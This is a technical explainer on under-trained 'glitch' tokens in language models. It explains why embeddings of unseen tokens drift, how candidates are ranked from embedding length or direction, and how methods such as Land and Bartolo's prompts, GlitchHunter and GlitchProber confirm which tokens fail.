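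Here *y* is 1 if token *i* is the correct next token and 0 if it isn't. When the token is correct, the bracket is negative and the step moves its vector towards *h*, which raises its score in similar contexts. When it is wrong, the step moves the vector away from *h*. An unseen token is never correct, so ignoring decay, a simple gradient step always has the same form:

$$e_i \leftarrow e_i - \eta\, p_i\, h$$

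Each push is tiny because it scales with the probability the model gives the token, which is around 0.00002 at the start of training for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. But a batch of 4 million tokens contains 4 million such pushes, which together are about as strong as 80 pushes at full strength.

For a token that occurs in the training data, the updates that raise its score can balance those that lower it once the model predicts the token about as often as it appears. An unseen token gets no updates that raise its score, so the score keeps falling until the token's probability is so low that further updates hardly matter, or until weight decay offsets them.

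All unseen tokens get nearly the same updates, since the hidden states are the same and the tokens' probabilities are similar. If the hidden states have a nonzero average, the parts they share add up and much of the rest cancels. The output embeddings of unseen tokens therefore drift in a common direction, roughly opposite to the average hidden state. Weight decay also makes these embeddings more alike by shrinking the random starting vectors that made them different.

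Researchers had described this drift before anyone wrote about glitch tokens. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) credits Biś and colleagues (2021) with tracing it to constant updates that push rare and unused tokens in a consistent direction. According to *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024), rare tokens cluster together regardless of their meaning or grammar. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) describes token embeddings more generally becoming similar to each other, which makes it harder for a model to learn how words are related.

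If training adds the same vector *c* to every output embedding, every score changes by the same amount, *c* · *h*, so the probabilities stay the same. An unseen token is at a disadvantage only because its vector has moved relative to the others.

### When one matrix does both jobs

With tied embeddings, an unseen token has a single vector, which gets gradient only from the output side. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's original post made this point and noted that training would then shape the vector entirely to give the token a very low score. When the token appears in a prompt, the model uses that same vector as input, as if it represented a word.

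Models in the same family can differ in whether they tie their embeddings, as OLMo 1B does and OLMo 7B doesn't. In a tied model, an unseen token's vector isn't necessarily especially short, so its direction is a better sign of under-training than its length. Methods for finding under-trained tokens account for whether the embeddings are tied.

The calculation predicts the direction of the drift but not its distance. That may be why Rumbelow and Watkins found the odd tokens near the centre in the smallest GPT-2 model and far from it in GPT2-xl, although both models have tied embeddings.

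### An input that the layers never learned to read

The simplest explanation for the misbehaviour is that the token's input embedding is unlike anything the later layers learned to use. To repeat a token, the layers must identify it from its input embedding and then produce a hidden state that matches its output embedding. They learn to do this for tokens in the training text. An unseen token's input embedding is a shrunken random vector, an unchanged random vector or, in a tied model, a vector shaped for a different purpose. None of these contains information about the token's spelling or meaning.

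A vector with 5% of its original length can still have a strong effect, because many current models rescale vectors to a standard size before each layer processes them. The layers then process a direction that acquired no meaning during training.

This explains why GPT-4 miscounted the letters of " davidjl", a task that doesn't require producing the token. It may also explain why some prompts gave different answers at temperature 0, since several answers may have almost equal scores if the model gets very little information from the input.

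If this explanation is right, a model should also confuse unseen tokens with each other, since their input embeddings are either very similar or equally meaningless. Rumbelow and Watkins's examples show signs of this. When they asked davinci-instruct-beta about "EStreamFrame", " externalTo" and "GoldMagikarp", some of its answers named "SpaceEngineers", another of the odd tokens.

Other answers fit less well. For " InstoreAndOnline" the model gave "Institute" and "Instruction", which begin with the same four letters, and for " Skydragon" one of its answers was "Dragons". A model can't get a token's opening letters from a meaningless vector. These tokens were probably under-trained rather than untrained, occurring a few times in GPT-3's training data, enough for the model to learn something about their spelling.

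A model can fail to produce a token that it reads normally, so unfamiliar input can't be the whole explanation. Land and Bartolo found that the weights of AI21's Jamba model clearly show that its start-of-text token was present in training. Yet when they prompted the model to repeat the token, the highest probability it reached was about 0.00000001. They note that Jamba's probabilities are unusually extreme in general. But a start-of-text token comes before everything else, so it is hardly ever the correct next token, and training changes its output embedding in the same way as an unseen token's.

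### An output vector inside the cloud

Another explanation is geometric. Some output embeddings may be in positions where they can never get the highest score, whatever the hidden state is. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that this happens to any vector inside the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The proof is short. A vector inside the hull is a weighted average of other vectors, with positive weights *a* that add up to 1, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores:

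$$e_0 = \sum_i a_i e_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad h\cdot e_0 = \sum_i a_i\,(h\cdot e_i) \le \max_i\,(h\cdot e_i)$$

An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it, so at least one other token is always at least as likely as such a token. The model would therefore never choose it at temperature 0, and its probability could never be above 50%.

Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in small models. Using an approximate method, they classed 6,155 words as inside the hull in a recurrent model (an older design than the transformer) with 50-dimensional embeddings, and 2,064 with 200 dimensions. They also tested a stronger design, and there the average peak probability of the 500 inside words with the highest peaks was 0.4% with 50 dimensions and 40% with 200. So the effect weakens as the number of dimensions grows, and GPT-J has 4,096.

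*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions*, a post from the discussion of Rumbelow and Watkins's findings, applied the idea to glitch tokens. Its author couldn't calculate the hull in 4,096 dimensions, and sampled it instead. A program drew 3 million random directions, treated each as a hidden state and recorded which of GPT-J's 50,257 tokens scored highest, since a token inside the hull never would.

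In total, 510 tokens (1% of the vocabulary) never won. They included 85 (64%) of the 133 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had called "truly weird", among them " SolidGoldMagikarp". In a control test with 50,257 random embeddings, each embedding won between 16 and 146 times, so chance does not explain the zeros in GPT-J.

But they don't show that the tokens are inside the hull. The first 93 tokens in the vocabulary are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks that GPT-J can write, yet 72 of them never won either. The other 48 weird tokens won at least once, so the hull can't explain their failures.

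The control also doesn't account for length, because random embeddings all have nearly the same length. With 50,257 tokens, the winning score in a random direction is usually about four standard deviations above the average. A vector half as long as the others would need a score more than eight of its own standard deviations above the average, which practically never happens in 3 million draws. But it would win easily if a hidden state pointed straight at it, unless a longer vector pointed the same way, so the test can't distinguish short vectors from vectors inside the hull.

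The post also doesn't say clearly which of GPT-J's two matrices the vectors came from. If they were input embeddings, the weird tokens' vectors were very short, and the zeros are unrelated to what GPT-J can output.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, describe an exact test for whether any hidden state gives a chosen token the highest score. They first try the token's own output embedding as the hidden state. If another token wins, they reflect the hidden state across the boundary between the two tokens and try again, up to 2,500 times. If that fails, they use linear programming, which either finds a suitable hidden state or proves there is none.

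The test found no impossible tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2, and needed only one step for most tokens. It found some in 13 of 143 translation models, but they were mainly single characters and junk. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same test also found none in two more language models.

A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's post found a more direct counterexample by using a prompt-search program to change 10% of the tokens in a text. GPT-2 then predicted "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a probability above 99%, while a token inside the hull could never have passed 50%. The program achieved this by inserting the string wherever it could.

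A token can be hard to produce without being impossible. *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp like tokens* looks for tokens that score lower than some other token even when the hidden state points in the direction of their own output embedding. The post lists 33 printable ones in GPT2-xl, and 29 of them score lower than the same token, "rawdownload". In the smallest GPT-2 model, 11 of 14 score lower than " pione", a fragment of "pioneer".

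The drift on the output side would produce this pattern. If many vectors point in nearly the same direction, a hidden state aimed at any of them gives the highest score to the longest. A shorter one can score highest only if the hidden state is tilted to exploit the small differences between them, and the model was never trained to do that. The post also labels some tokens as truly impossible, which contradicts Grivas and colleagues' result for GPT-2, but its author later warned of a bug in the code. With the bug corrected, probably fewer tokens are impossible and more are merely hard.

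### A score trained to be very low

The remaining explanation is that training gives the token a very low score in nearly every context. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model's layers might add the same vector to every hidden state, while the output embeddings of unseen tokens point in the opposite direction. The dot product of the two would then add a large negative number to each unseen token's score, whatever the rest of the hidden state contains.

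Such a low score can defeat a model that has read the token correctly. Suppose the layers recognise the token and would normally copy it with a probability of 99%. Its odds are 99 to 1, and a probability of 1% requires odds of 1 to 99. Odds change exponentially with the score, so the necessary drop is

$$\ln(99 \times 99) \approx 9.2$$

A handicap of 9.2 would therefore lower the token's probability to the 1% threshold that Land and Bartolo use for confirmation. A prompt with many copies of the token might still overcome a smaller handicap.

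This explains Jamba's start marker better than either of the other accounts. It also explains why a model that can't produce the single token for a string might still write the string from ordinary pieces, since each piece has a well-trained output embedding. But a low output score doesn't affect how a model processes a token in its input, so it can't explain GPT-4's miscount of " davidjl".

It also doesn't predict which word the model will give instead. If the hidden state pointed at the token's output embedding and the next-best token won, GPT2-xl would output "rawdownload" for most of the hard tokens. In Rumbelow and Watkins's tests, the GPT-3 models instead replaced different tokens with different words, such as "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "dog" for " DevOnline". These are different models, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the variety suggests that how the layers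 process the input still influences the answer, even when the model can't output the correct token.

A token that never occurred in training is likely to have both a faulty input and a very low output score, and a simple repetition test can't distinguish their effects. Replacing the token's input embedding with a well-trained one, while leaving its output embedding unchanged, could separate them. If the model could then describe the string but still not repeat it as a single token, the remaining fault would be on the output side.

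## Finding candidates from the tokenizer and the weights

A vocabulary can have more than 200,000 entries, and prompting a model with all of them is slow. Land and Bartolo therefore first sort the vocabulary using only the tokenizer, then rank the remaining entries by an indicator (a number they calculate from the model's embeddings), and prompt the model with only the entries most likely to be under-trained. They presented the method at a conference in November 2024, and other researchers were still using their library, magikarp, in 2026.

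### Sorting the vocabulary with the tokenizer

An entry with number *i* passes the check for unreachable tokens if decoding it and encoding the result gives back the same single number:

$$\mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}(i)) = [\,i\,]$$

GPT-2's entries for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " practition" both pass, while the emoji entries in Command R fail. A pass shows that at least one input produces the token, but the token may still be absent from the model's training data.

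Partial characters must be removed before this check. A decoder can't turn two bytes of a three-byte character into text, so it usually substitutes a replacement symbol, which then encodes to a different number. The entry would look unreachable even if real text often produces it. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how often text produces partial characters with the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a recent Alibaba model. Single bytes of split characters make up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian web text, 0.44% in Chinese and 45% in Amharic, whose script the vocabulary barely covers. A program can find partial characters by testing whether each entry's raw bytes are valid UTF-8 by themselves.

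Special tokens, such as the marker that starts a text, also need their own list. Their names usually have angle or square brackets around them, so a simple pattern finds most of them. The pattern also matches HTML tags, which some vocabularies include as ordinary entries, so the matches are worth checking by hand.

| Result for an entry | Category | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The same number comes back | Ordinary | Rank it |
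| Other numbers come back | Unreachable | Report it separately |
| Its bytes are not valid text alone | Partial character | Report it separately |
| Its name is a control marker | Special | Rank it only if the tokenizer accepts the name as plain text |

Land and Bartolo exclude unreachable entries and partial characters from the later steps because they can't automatically build text prompts from them. In OLMo v1.7, this left 49,575 of the 50,280 entries.

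The tokenizer's settings can make normal entries fail the check. Some tokenizers add a start marker to everything they encode, so they return two numbers instead of one. Others put a space in front of the text, which turns a word ending into a different token. To avoid these problems, the program can switch off the marker and encode the string after a fixed character, then remove that character's tokens. If thousands of normal-looking word endings fail, the settings are the likely cause. A smaller group of failures with something in common, like OLMo's combinations of spaces and line breaks, is more likely to come from a real fault in the tokenizer.

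### Why not use the token's number?

BPE adds frequent strings first, so tokens with higher IDs tend to be rarer, but there are too many exceptions to choose candidates by ID alone. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares the IDs of GPT-2's tokens with their frequencies in 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText and reports a rank correlation of −0.725, where −1 would mean that every token was rarer than the one before it.

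Some of the exceptions come very early in the vocabulary. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) built a BPE tokenizer for computer code and trained a small model with it. Some entries from the first 5,000 merges, in a vocabulary of 32,768, looked under-trained from the weights. They included "FHIR" and "HPFHIRConstants", which came from a single project, and "chordie", from a collection of guitar tools. A list of the highest-numbered entries would have missed them. An entry's number depends only on the text used to build the tokenizer, whereas the weights also depend on what the model trained on.

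### Ranking by length when the embeddings are untied

The choice of indicator depends on whether the model has one embedding matrix or two, which the configuration file of an open model usually states. If there are two, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the length of the input embedding *v*, starting with the shortest:

$$I_{\text{length}}(i) = \lVert v_i \rVert = \sqrt{v_{i1}^2 + v_{i2}^2 + \dots + v_{id}^2}$$

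Here *d* is the number of dimensions. An embedding of (0.03, −0.04) has length 0.05 and would rank ahead of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Ranking by length works because an unseen token's input embedding gets no gradient and can only shrink or stay where it started.

The calculation needs only a small part of the model. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, each of the two matrices has 200,064 rows of 6,144 numbers, at two bytes per number. Zhang, Tong and colleagues downloaded just these matrices, 4.9 GB in total, and never ran the model.

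They did the same for three other models and compared ordinary tokens with rows that no text can select, or with reserved tokens where a model had no such rows. The difference can be clear in models from 2026.

| Model | Median length, unused rows | Median length, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 |

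No fixed cut-off would suit all four models. A length of 0.2 is typical of an unused row in the Qwen models but ten times the typical value in MiniMax. Lengths are useful for ranking tokens within one model, but comparing them between models requires a reference from each.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues studied the 256 single-byte entries, which make a good test because UTF-8 never uses 13 of them. In all four models, exactly those 13 had embeddings far shorter than the trained ones. The bytes F1 to F3 (in hexadecimal) are valid but never occurred in the 540 MB of public text that the researchers collected. Their embeddings were still of normal length, so these bytes had evidently appeared in the training data. For very rare tokens, the weights can be better evidence of training than a search through a sample of public text.

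Length is a poor measure of frequency once a token is well trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, the median length rises to 0.96 for tokens that make up about one in 180,000 of the text, then falls to 0.79 for tokens as common as one in 560. Some of the most common tokens are therefore shorter than much rarer ones. This hardly affects the search, since 0.79 is still about four times the length of an unused row, but it does mean that a token's place in the middle of the ranking carries little information. (The frequencies are estimates, from public text in proportions that the researchers had to assume.)

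The choice of matrix also matters. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rank correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its embedding vector is 0.68 for the input embeddings and 0.03 for the output embeddings.

### Ranking by direction when they are tied

With tied embeddings, short vectors are no longer a reliable sign of under-training. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that many of the longest vectors in GPT-2 belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens. Sorting vectors from shortest to longest would put these tokens near the bottom of the candidate list.

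The same work helps explain the long vectors. GPT-2 adds one fixed vector to every hidden state just before it scores the vocabulary. Tokens with longer embeddings tend to have a more negative dot product with that vector, which lowers their scores in every context. Land and Bartolo had suggested that models keep the scores of unseen tokens low in roughly this way.

For tied models, Land and Bartolo therefore compare directions. They take a set *R* of entries that they know to be unused, average their embeddings *e* and measure each token's cosine distance from the average *r*:

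$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} e_j, \qquad I_{\text{cos}}(i) = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot r}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The tokens with the smallest distances are the candidates.

Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose the known unused entries are (−4, 2) and (−4, 4). Their average is

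$$r = \left(\tfrac{-4-4}{2}, \tfrac{2+4}{2}\right) = (-4, 3), \qquad \lVert r \rVert = \sqrt{16+9} = 5$$

For a token B at (−3, 4), which also has length 5, the distance is

$$1 - \frac{(-3)(-4) + (4)(3)}{5 \times 5} = 1 - \frac{24}{25} = 0.04$$

The same calculation for three more tokens gives the following results:

| Token | Vector | Length | Dot product with *r* | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
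| A | (−8, 6) | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| B | (−3, 4) | 5 | 24 | 0.04 |
| C | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| D | (4, 3) | 5 | −7 | 1.28 |

A and B are the candidates. The two reference entries are 0.016 and 0.010 from their average, so B is only a little further away than they are. Ranking by length would have put C first and A last.

A component that all the output embeddings share can distort this indicator. Adding the same vector to every output embedding changes the cosines but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, as the earlier calculation showed. In the example, adding (−40, 30) to every vector brings all the distances below 0.01 and moves C ahead of B, with C at about 0.00005 and B at about 0.0003. Subtracting the average output embedding of the whole vocabulary from every vector before calculating the cosines removes the effect.

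This indicator also works on the output embeddings of models with two embedding matrices. Chizhov and colleagues used magikarp to calculate two indicators for each token, plotted one against the other, and ranked tokens by their distance from the corner where known unused entries lie. Other methods don't need known unused entries as a reference. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* breaks the output matrix into its main directions and suggests that some of the weaker ones may pick out the same anomalies. It also describes GlitchHunter, a 2024 method that links tokens with similar embeddings and looks for unusually dense clusters.

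### Choosing the reference tokens

The accuracy of the cosine indicator depends on its reference entries. Land and Bartolo use placeholders and the bytes F5 to FF (245 to 255 in decimal), which never occur in valid UTF-8. But a byte's value often differs from its number in the vocabulary. Entries 0 to 255 of Qwen's vocabulary are the 256 bytes, in an order inherited from GPT-2. There, bytes 245 to 255 are entries 177 to 187, while entry 245 is byte 151, which is common in normal text. Someone who assumed the two numbers matched would build the reference from well-trained tokens.

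Padding rows are better still, if the model has them. Developers often round up the number of rows in the matrix, and the tokenizer has no string for the extra ones. Qwen3.8's matrix has 248,320 rows for 248,077 entries, which leaves 243 rows that can never occur in training. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash has three. More rows are better because the reference vectors still contain some of their random starting values. If these are independent, averaging *n* vectors reduces the random part by a factor of √*n*, which is about 16 for 243 rows and 1.7 for three.

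Placeholders need more care because a few of them appear by name in training data. It helps to measure each reference entry's distance from the average of the others and drop any outliers.

MiniCPM5-2B shows another way reserved tokens can mislead. Its 478 reserved tokens have input embeddings of exactly zero, evidently because the developers set them to zero, while the input embeddings of bytes that never occur have lengths between 0.03 and 0.33. The reserved tokens also share a single output embedding. If their output embeddings started out equal, training would have updated them equally, and the shared vector would be a very good reference for what training does to an unseen token. If the developers copied the vector in after training, it shows nothing about that. The weights alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

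Anyone training a model can avoid the problem by adding a few dummy tokens to the vocabulary and keeping them out of the data. *MUTANT* did this, and so did Chizhov and colleagues, who reserved three tokens in each of their small models. They write that the embeddings of these tokens don't change during training. That can't be quite right, because their models have tied embeddings and the output side updates every row at every step. The dummies are a useful reference because they drift in the same way as other unseen tokens.

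For an unfamiliar tied model with no obvious unused entries, one can start with a guess, such as token 0, and check the top-ranked tokens. If they are mostly odd strings and placeholders, some of them can replace the guess in a second run. If they are normal words related to the guessed token, the guess was wrong.

### Why the list stops at 2%

Land and Bartolo keep the 2% of tokens that rank as most likely to be under-trained, which is about 1,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000. They chose this cutoff to limit the amount of prompting without missing too many faulty tokens. It doesn't mark a natural boundary in the data, so the list is just as long for a model with hardly any faulty tokens, such as GPT-NeoX.

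A list of candidates is therefore not a count of under-trained tokens. Chizhov and colleagues, for example, break down the lowest 2% of the vocabulary in each of three code models, without prompting the models. In Qwen2.5 Coder, 93% of these candidates contain non-Latin characters, compared with 61% in CodeGemma and 3% in StarCoder2. Another 44% of the StarCoder2 candidates are all or part of a variable or function name. These figures give a good idea of where to look in each vocabulary, but they don't show how many of the candidates are faulty.

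For some models, 2% is too little. Chizhov and colleagues also trained a 100-million-parameter model with an ordinary BPE tokenizer built from a small sample of their code data. They prompted the model with 646 candidates and confirmed 640. Because 99% were confirmed, the list almost certainly ended too soon. In a separate test, they removed tokens from the vocabulary in order of the indicator, and losing the first 2,000 did not change how compactly the tokenizer encoded new code. At least that many entries, about three times the number they prompted, were therefore of no use for encoding it.

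A sensible rule is to stop searching if the model correctly repeats all of the last few dozen candidates on the list, and to test the next 2% if it still fails on many of them.

### How well the ranking did on OLMo

The best check of the method uses OLMo v1.7, because its developers published the training data. Land and Bartolo counted how often each token occurred in that data, which isn't possible for most models, and found that the indicators tracked the counts.

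They also prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens, to see what the 2% cut-off misses. This confirmed 191. Testing only the top 993 confirmed 175 of them, so one-fiftieth of the work found 92% of the tokens:

$$\frac{175}{191} \approx 0.92, \qquad \frac{993}{49{,}575} \approx 0.02$$

A random selection of 993 tokens would be expected to include about four of the 191. More than one in six candidates failed, compared with about one in 3,000 of the remaining tokens. (Land and Bartolo's main table gives 178 instead of 175. The lower number matches their separate count for the input-length indicator, so the difference probably comes from the choice of indicator.)

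The 92% measures agreement with the prompt test. A token can fail that test for reasons other than a lack of training, so the 16 missed tokens are not necessarily under-trained. OLMo v1.7 is also a favourable case, because it has untied embeddings and weight decay shrinks the input embeddings of unseen tokens almost to zero. The result doesn't show how many tokens the cosine indicator would miss in a tied model.

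### How common under-trained tokens are

Land and Bartolo applied the method to a wide range of open models and estimated that under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. The table gives some of their 2024 results as shares of the vocabulary. Every model listed is at least two years old.

| Model | Released | Embeddings | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
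| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | Tied | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 2021 | Untied | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 2022 | Untied | 10 | 0.02% |
| Phi-2 | 2023 | Untied | 103 | 0.20% |
| Rakuten 7B | 2024 | Untied | 66 | 0.14% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 2024 | Untied | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | Untied | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | Tied | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 2024 | Tied | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2024 | Untied | 2,450 | 1.6% |

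Most of these models fall within the range. GPT-NeoX is well below it, and Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2B are above it. The method can't return much more than 2% for any model, because it tests no more than that, so the upper end of the estimate is less certain than the lower.

The counts leave out partial characters and unreachable entries, such as Command R's emojis.

The estimate may not hold for current models. Vocabularies have grown, from about 152,000 entries in Qwen1.5 to 248,000 in Qwen3.8, and a larger vocabulary has more room for rare strings. Training sets have also grown, which gives rare strings more chances to occur. Zhang, Tong and colleagues found that the length indicator still separates unused rows from trained ones in models from 2026, but they looked at the single-byte entries and didn't count the under-trained tokens in the rest of the vocabulary.

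### Where the ranking can mislead

The length indicator assumes that unseen tokens end up shorter than trained ones, and unusual weight decay can weaken that assumption. In GPT-NeoX, Pythia and the first version of OLMo, unseen tokens keep their starting length. The ranking still works in such models if training has made the other embeddings clearly longer. If the starting values were large, the unseen tokens could be in the middle of the ranking or even at the far end. It is then safer to rank tokens by how close their length is to that of known unused entries:

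$$I(i) = \big|\, \lVert v_i \rVert - \ell_0 \,\big|$$

Here ℓ₀ is the median length of the unused entries. In Qwen3.8-27B it would be 0.228.

Control tokens that occur only as input, such as Jamba's start-of-text marker, cause a different kind of error. Their input embeddings look trained but their output embeddings look untrained, so checking only the output side, or only the prompts, would lead to the wrong conclusion that the tokens were missing from training. For control tokens in untied models, it is best to calculate both the input and output indicators and treat a mismatch as a sign that the token occurs only as input or only as output.

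Errors in the tokenizer's settings can affect the ranking as well as the sorting. If the program loads a tokenizer from a different version of the model, the strings no longer match the rows, and the candidates will look like a random selection of normal words. If it includes the padding rows, they will fill the top of the list; with Qwen3.8, they would take up 243 of the roughly 5,000 places. Both mistakes are easy to spot in the first hundred entries.

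Some tokens fail for reasons that these indicators don't detect. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss models can't handle some tokens that have long embeddings.

Land and Bartolo tested only BPE vocabularies. Unigram, the main alternative, starts with a very large vocabulary and removes the entries that contribute least to predicting the text. The indicators should carry over to Unigram, because they depend on how the model was trained and not on how the vocabulary was built. The share of under-trained tokens may well differ, because Unigram doesn't build long tokens by merging shorter ones and so doesn't need to keep the shorter ones.

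## Confirming candidates by testing the model

A token whose embedding looks untrained may not cause trouble, so researchers test it by putting it in a prompt and checking what the model does. The result depends heavily on what they ask and how they score the answer. Published counts of faulty tokens in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, range from 20 to 6,425.

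### What counts as failure

Land and Bartolo test whether a model can produce a token at all, using three prompts that make this very easy. The first describes a device that repeats its input and shows the token going in and coming out 19 times before the model has to produce it again. The second is a question to an assistant about what the token means, placed after an example in which the assistant starts its reply by quoting the word it was asked about. The third repeats the token over and over. All three work on models without instruction tuning.

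For each prompt, the program generates three tokens at temperature 0 and records the probability of the target token *t* at every step. It keeps the highest of the nine numbers:

$$P_{\max}(t) = \max_{q \in \{1,2,3\}} \; \max_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} \; p(t \mid \text{prompt } q, \text{step } k)$$

A token is confirmed if its highest probability across nine chances, spread over three prompts, is below 0.01 (1%). For example, a token whose highest probabilities on the three prompts are 0.2%, 0.7% and 3% would not be confirmed, even though at temperature 0 the model would choose a different token every time. Land and Bartolo chose a strict threshold because they wanted the most reliable cases, and they acknowledge that some tokens they reject can still cause errors.

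The test can also wrongly confirm tokens that the model knows well, such as Jamba's start-of-text marker, which occurs only as input. A model with a strong bias towards English may translate a foreign word instead of copying it. Models also tend to drop a leading space and write "dog" for " dog", which is a different token. Land and Bartolo vary the quotation marks and spacing in their prompts to compensate for this.

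The other common tests look at the text of the answer instead of a probability.

| Test | Correct result for "Hello" | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo's prompts | The token reaches 1% at least once | To be able to write the token as a unit |
| Exact repetition | Hello | To identify the string and write it, in any tokens |
| Spelling | H-e-l-l-o | To know the letters and their order |
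| Counting | 5 | To know how many letters there are |

Exact repetition is usually harder to pass than Land and Bartolo's test. A token that the model gives a probability of 20% passes their test, but it fails exact repetition if the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 40%. A token can also fail their test and pass exact repetition, because a model that can't produce the single token may still write the string from smaller pieces. Spelling and counting tests don't require the model to produce the token. They test what the model has learned about the token's letters, which it never receives as input.

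### Searching for clusters

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, classed a token as a glitch token if it failed at least one of three tasks, which were repetition, spelling and counting. They tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, that use three vocabularies with 182,517 entries in total. Each prompt included three worked examples and the opening of the answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string:", to make the model less likely to refuse or misunderstand. They found 7,895 glitch tokens.

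Three of the researchers then sorted the wrong answers into five kinds.

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Llama 2 13B returned "werden" for "wurden" |
| Incapability | GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word |
| Hallucinatory completion | Llama 2 7B spelled "atform" as F-A-R-M-T-B |
| Question repetition | GPT-3.5 answered "BundleOrNil" with the opening phrase of the reply |
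| Random characters | Mistral 7B returned a row of carets for a brace and a backslash |

The mix of failure types varies a lot between models. In the repetition task, random characters made up 80% of GPT-3.5's failures but only 30% of Llama 2 7B's. Refusals occurred only in GPT-4 and never exceeded 3%. Every counting error falls under hallucinatory completion because the model simply outputs the wrong number.

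A second classification sorts the tokens by appearance: words run together ("ByPrimaryKey"), meaningless strings of letters, strings without any letters, mixtures of letters and other characters, and strings with characters outside basic English text, such as "réalis". (Li and colleagues call the last group "special tokens", a name that usually means control markers.) Strings without letters were the largest group in GPT-4, at 48%, and strings with non-English characters were the largest in Llama 2 7B, at 46%. This classification doesn't explain why the tokens fail. "Réalis" is probably a fragment of French words such as "réalisé", while "ByPrimaryKey" is a standard phrase in database code.

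Li and colleagues also noticed that the failing tokens lay close together in embedding space, and built a search tool, GlitchHunter, on this. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with more weight on closer ones, and a clustering method called the Leiden algorithm divides the resulting network into tightly connected groups. GlitchHunter then prompts the model with a random 5% of each group and drops the groups where nothing fails. It rebuilds the network from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until no more groups drop out. (The published rule keeps a group if its share of failures is at least a threshold, and sets the threshold to zero, which would keep every group. The program presumably requires at least one failure.)

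On eight open models, GlitchHunter processed an average of 0.54 million tokens, compared with 2.03 million for testing the whole vocabulary. Its times for the individual models average about 83 minutes, compared with 365 for a full test, although Li and colleagues give GlitchHunter's average as 72. GlitchHunter found 63% of the known glitch tokens, ranging from 45% in ChatGLM-6B to 80% in Vicuna-13B, with no false alarms in seven of the eight models.

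One of their comparisons is weaker than it should be. They report that picking half the vocabulary at random found 39% of the glitch tokens, when a random half should contain about 50%. If a program makes half as many draws as there are tokens, and can draw the same token twice, the expected share is

$$1 - e^{-1/2} \approx 0.39$$

so this is probably what happened. GlitchHunter's list is still far more useful than half the vocabulary, because nearly everything on it fails.

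The main weakness is the sampling. Suppose a group has 100 tokens, of which three are glitch tokens. A 5% sample contains five tokens, and the probability that it misses all three is

$$\frac{95 \times 94 \times 93}{100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 0.86$$

GlitchHunter would then usually drop the group and never return to it. This makes it easy to miss glitch tokens that lie among normal ones, which may be why it missed over a third.

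### Reading the inner activations

Two tokens can have similar embeddings and still affect the model's layers differently. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for signs of glitch tokens in the layers themselves. They first asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B to repeat each of its 32,000 vocabulary entries, using one plain request with no worked examples. It failed on 6,425, or 20%.

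They then recorded the model's attention patterns, which show how much weight it gives to each earlier token, and values from its multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of the layers that process each position separately. The values formed fairly compact groups for tokens that the model repeated correctly and were scattered for the others. The differences were largest in the later layers, from about layer 19 to layer 31. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Qwen-7B, where most attention values were between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for failing ones. In Mistral 7B the typical values were closer together, at around 0.5 and 0.7.

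GlitchProber turns this into a detector. It labels a small sample of tokens by prompting, records their activations and compresses them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions that vary most. A support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes, learns to separate the failing tokens from the rest. GlitchProber then classifies the remaining vocabulary from activations alone. On five open models it reached an average F1 score of 0.86. This score combines precision *P*, the share of flagged tokens that really fail, with recall *R*, the share of failing tokens that it flags:

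$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For example, a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.82 would give an F1 score of about 0.86. Zhang and colleagues also report that their method takes about 40% less time than earlier methods. The model still has to process every token once, so most of the time saved must come from not generating and checking an answer for each token.

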